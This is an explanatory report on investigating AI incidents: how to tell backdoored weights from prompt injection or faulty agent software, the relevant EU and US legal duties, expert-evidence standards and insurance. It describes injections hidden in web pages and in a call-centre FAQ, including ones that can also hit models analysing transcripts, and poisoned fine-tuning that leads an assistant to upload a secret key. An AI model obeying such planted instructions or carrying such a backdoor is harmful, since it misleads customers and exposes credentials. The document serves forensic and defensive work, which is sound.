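In the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, "attribution" means identifying the attacker. Much earlier, during initial triage, responders decide which components the incident affected and assign it to a category such as backdoor attack, prompt injection or "rogue agentic AI". They will often be guessing, because all three can produce the same log entry. The category should stay provisional, since it may determine which team investigates and what evidence that team keeps.

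The framework calls for revisiting root causes during repair and again in a review one to two weeks after the incident ends. The causes listed for the review are design flaws, badly implemented controls, operational failures and novel attack techniques. A backdoored model might count as a novel attack, but an intact model that misbehaved doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

Investigators should keep the model's raw output, because the same prompt may not produce it again. Attackers can also target AI tools that analyse logs. For example, an instruction hidden in a malicious web page might work on the original agent and then again on the model that reads the agent's transcript.

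The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) puts more emphasis on finding and isolating the faulty part. It recommends that operators of systems with retrieval record the prompt and retrieved sources for each output, and that they be able to shut down retrieval without stopping the rest of the service. Shutting down retrieval works as a rough component swap, but it can't distinguish an ordinary injection from a backdoor whose trigger is in a retrieved document, because it would stop both.

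In one of the institute's invented cases, a call-centre assistant tells customers that all returns are free because someone has hidden an injection in its list of frequently asked questions. One company built the model, another adapted it and a third deployed it. The first two companies find nothing wrong, nobody has a record of the change, and the third returns the project to a trial phase without learning the cause. In the version with good records, the system flags the edit immediately and switches to a safe list. These stories illustrate the idea but don't test it, and the institute says its book isn't a list of best practices.

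Both guides build on SP 800-61 Revision 3, the current incident-response guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST recommends that responders establish what happened and its root cause, and preserve the integrity and origin of their evidence. Because SP 800-61 covers cybersecurity in general, it doesn't explain how to distinguish a poisoned model from a faulty agent program.

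None of the three sets a threshold for sufficient evidence against a component, and in practice a company may never reach one. In *Responding to AI Incidents*, a presentation for companies, Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll warn that investigators may be unable to confirm the root cause because of limits on explaining a model's behaviour. They also expect difficulty in reproducing faults, getting help from outside suppliers and telling malicious activity from an unexpected result.

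### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, to record events automatically in enough detail for someone to trace how the systems functioned. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires something different. These logs should give grey-box investigators more evidence, although the Act doesn't require version attestation.

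Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. As of December 2026, an investigator therefore can't rely on the Act to guarantee that a high-risk system has usable logs.

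Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, which the Act defines as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. Because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before the postponed dates for the high-risk requirements, although it isn't one of those requirements.

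The provider can report an incident to the regulator before knowing which component failed. A reasonably likely link between the system as a whole and the harm is enough, and the provider may send an incomplete report first. This is realistic, because Anthropic needed more than a week to find one of the Claude Code bugs even with full access to its own software. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

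Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The leaked key would count as a serious incident only if it led to one of the listed harms, because the definition excludes near misses. If the cloud account held personal data, the company might have to notify the data-protection authority, whichever part of its assistant was at fault.

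In California, whether a developer must report an incident can depend on which component was compromised. Under the state's SB 53, one kind of "critical safety incident" occurs when someone steals a frontier model's weights, or accesses or modifies them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury. A developer that traced an injury to altered weights would have to report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the developer traced the same injury to a poisoned web page, this part of the definition wouldn't apply, though another part might. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition.

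### Claims for damage in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

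Proving a defect would be very hard for someone with only black-box access, so the directive shifts part of the burden. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

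Another presumption is especially relevant to AI. If the technology is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the case even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely. The same applies to the causal link. The defendant can then try to rebut either presumption.

A claimant can therefore win without showing whether the weights or the agent program was at fault. The manufacturer of the whole product still has reason to find out, because it may want to recover the compensation from the supplier of the defective component. An attack from outside doesn't remove the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product, such as a security weakness, also contributed to the damage.

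These rules wouldn't help the company with the leaked key. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data, but businesses can't claim for their commercial losses. The company would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law, and it may well need to show which supplier's component failed.

### Expert evidence in US courts

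Expert testimony in a US federal court must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether the field accepts it. Some state courts still rely mainly on whether the field generally accepts the method.

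Replays with component swaps should be relatively easy to defend, because investigators can measure the error rate on the system involved in the incident. A backdoor scanner's results are easier to challenge. An opponent could point out that Microsoft tested its scanner on too few clean models to establish a low false-alarm rate, or quote the TrojAI evaluators' conclusion that the problem is unsolved.

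Admissible evidence can still be too weak to prove a claim. In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than false. In the earlier scanner example, the 15% probability after an alarm alone falls well short of that standard. The 90% probability after an alarm and an isolated trigger phrase would meet it, but perhaps not the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts rarely calculate probabilities like this. The inputs were also partly judgements, so an expert who presented the 90% as a measurement would overstate the evidence.

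The legal claim determines whether the court needs to know which component failed. A customer whose data leaked may only have to prove that the company's system leaked it. If the company then sues the model's supplier, it will probably have to prove that the fault was in the model.

AI-generated evidence could avoid Rule 702's reliability tests if nobody presented it as expert testimony. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system but has no idea how it works. The committee he chairs drafted Rule 707 to apply the same tests to such output. The latest draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require notice to the other side.

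Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put the earliest possible start more than three years away. In June, the committee responsible for the next stage sent the rule back for more work, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Experts invited to a meeting in October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

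The delay matters little if an expert testifies about the investigation, because Rule 702 already covers any AI tools the expert relied on. It matters more if a company submits a scanner's printout with only a technician to explain it. A scanner that predicts whether a model has a backdoor would probably count as AI under the latest draft, while a program that compares two hashes would not.

Tools whose workings are confidential are a problem under either rule. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts disputes over training data, validation studies and error rates, which vendors may refuse to disclose. An investigator who expects a case to go to court should choose a tool that the other side's expert can examine.

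### Who should do the investigating?

An insurer may care more than a court about which component failed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recommend in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that insurers exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. They say three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could lead very many customers to file claims at once. Under such a policy, a company might be covered if a bug in its own agent program leaked the key, but not if a backdoor in its supplier's model did.

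Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that they approve panels of AI specialists in advance. A small company could then get expert help quickly. But the insurer would choose the experts whose findings determine whether it has to pay, so the policyholder should be able to appoint its own expert and rerun the tests. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for this insurance.

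Specialists would still need the provider's evidence. An insurance policy can require the customer to cooperate, but not a model provider that never signed it. Customers could use their contracts to require the provider to preserve the model and logs after an incident and to let an agreed outsider run tests. Public investigators can have stronger powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can legally compel companies to produce evidence.

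Trout and colleagues also want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, and NIST to run a voluntary, anonymised database like the one NASA runs for aviation safety. Both measures would help researchers learn how often each component is at fault. An anonymised summary would be of little use in an individual dispute, because the other side must be able to examine the evidence.

### What a sound finding should state

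In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case, the firm's final report gives a separate confidence level for each claim, high for the finding that the fine-tuning data was poisoned and lower for the explanation of how the attack worked in deployment. Rule 702 and *Daubert* also require tests and error rates that an opponent can challenge. The table applies both ideas to the leaked key, using the invented replay counts from earlier.

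| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company's fine-tuned weights were a cause of the leak. Who altered them, if anyone did, is unknown. |
| Tests | 1,000 replays for each pairing of weights and software. Suspect weights leaked 40 times with the suspect software and 38 times with the known-good software. Known-good weights leaked once and not at all. |
| Error rates | With known-good weights and the suspect software, the true leak rate could be as high as about 0.6%. |
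| Alternatives excluded | A fault in the agent program as the main cause. An injected instruction that works equally well on the known-good weights. |
| Alternatives still open | Poisoned data, a direct edit to the weights, or legitimate fine-tuning examples that happened to teach the behaviour. |
| Access lacked | The original developer's training data. |
| Custody | Hashes of the weights, software and prompt, the times of copying, and any changes between the leak and the copies. |
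| Investigator | Who chose the tests, who paid for them, and who else can repeat them. |

The list of explanations not yet ruled out is the easiest entry to omit, because clients usually want a single answer. In this example, calling the model "backdoored" would go beyond the evidence. The replays show that the fine-tuned weights made the leak far more likely, but the counts would be the same if ordinary training examples had taught the assistant to upload its settings whenever a test failed.
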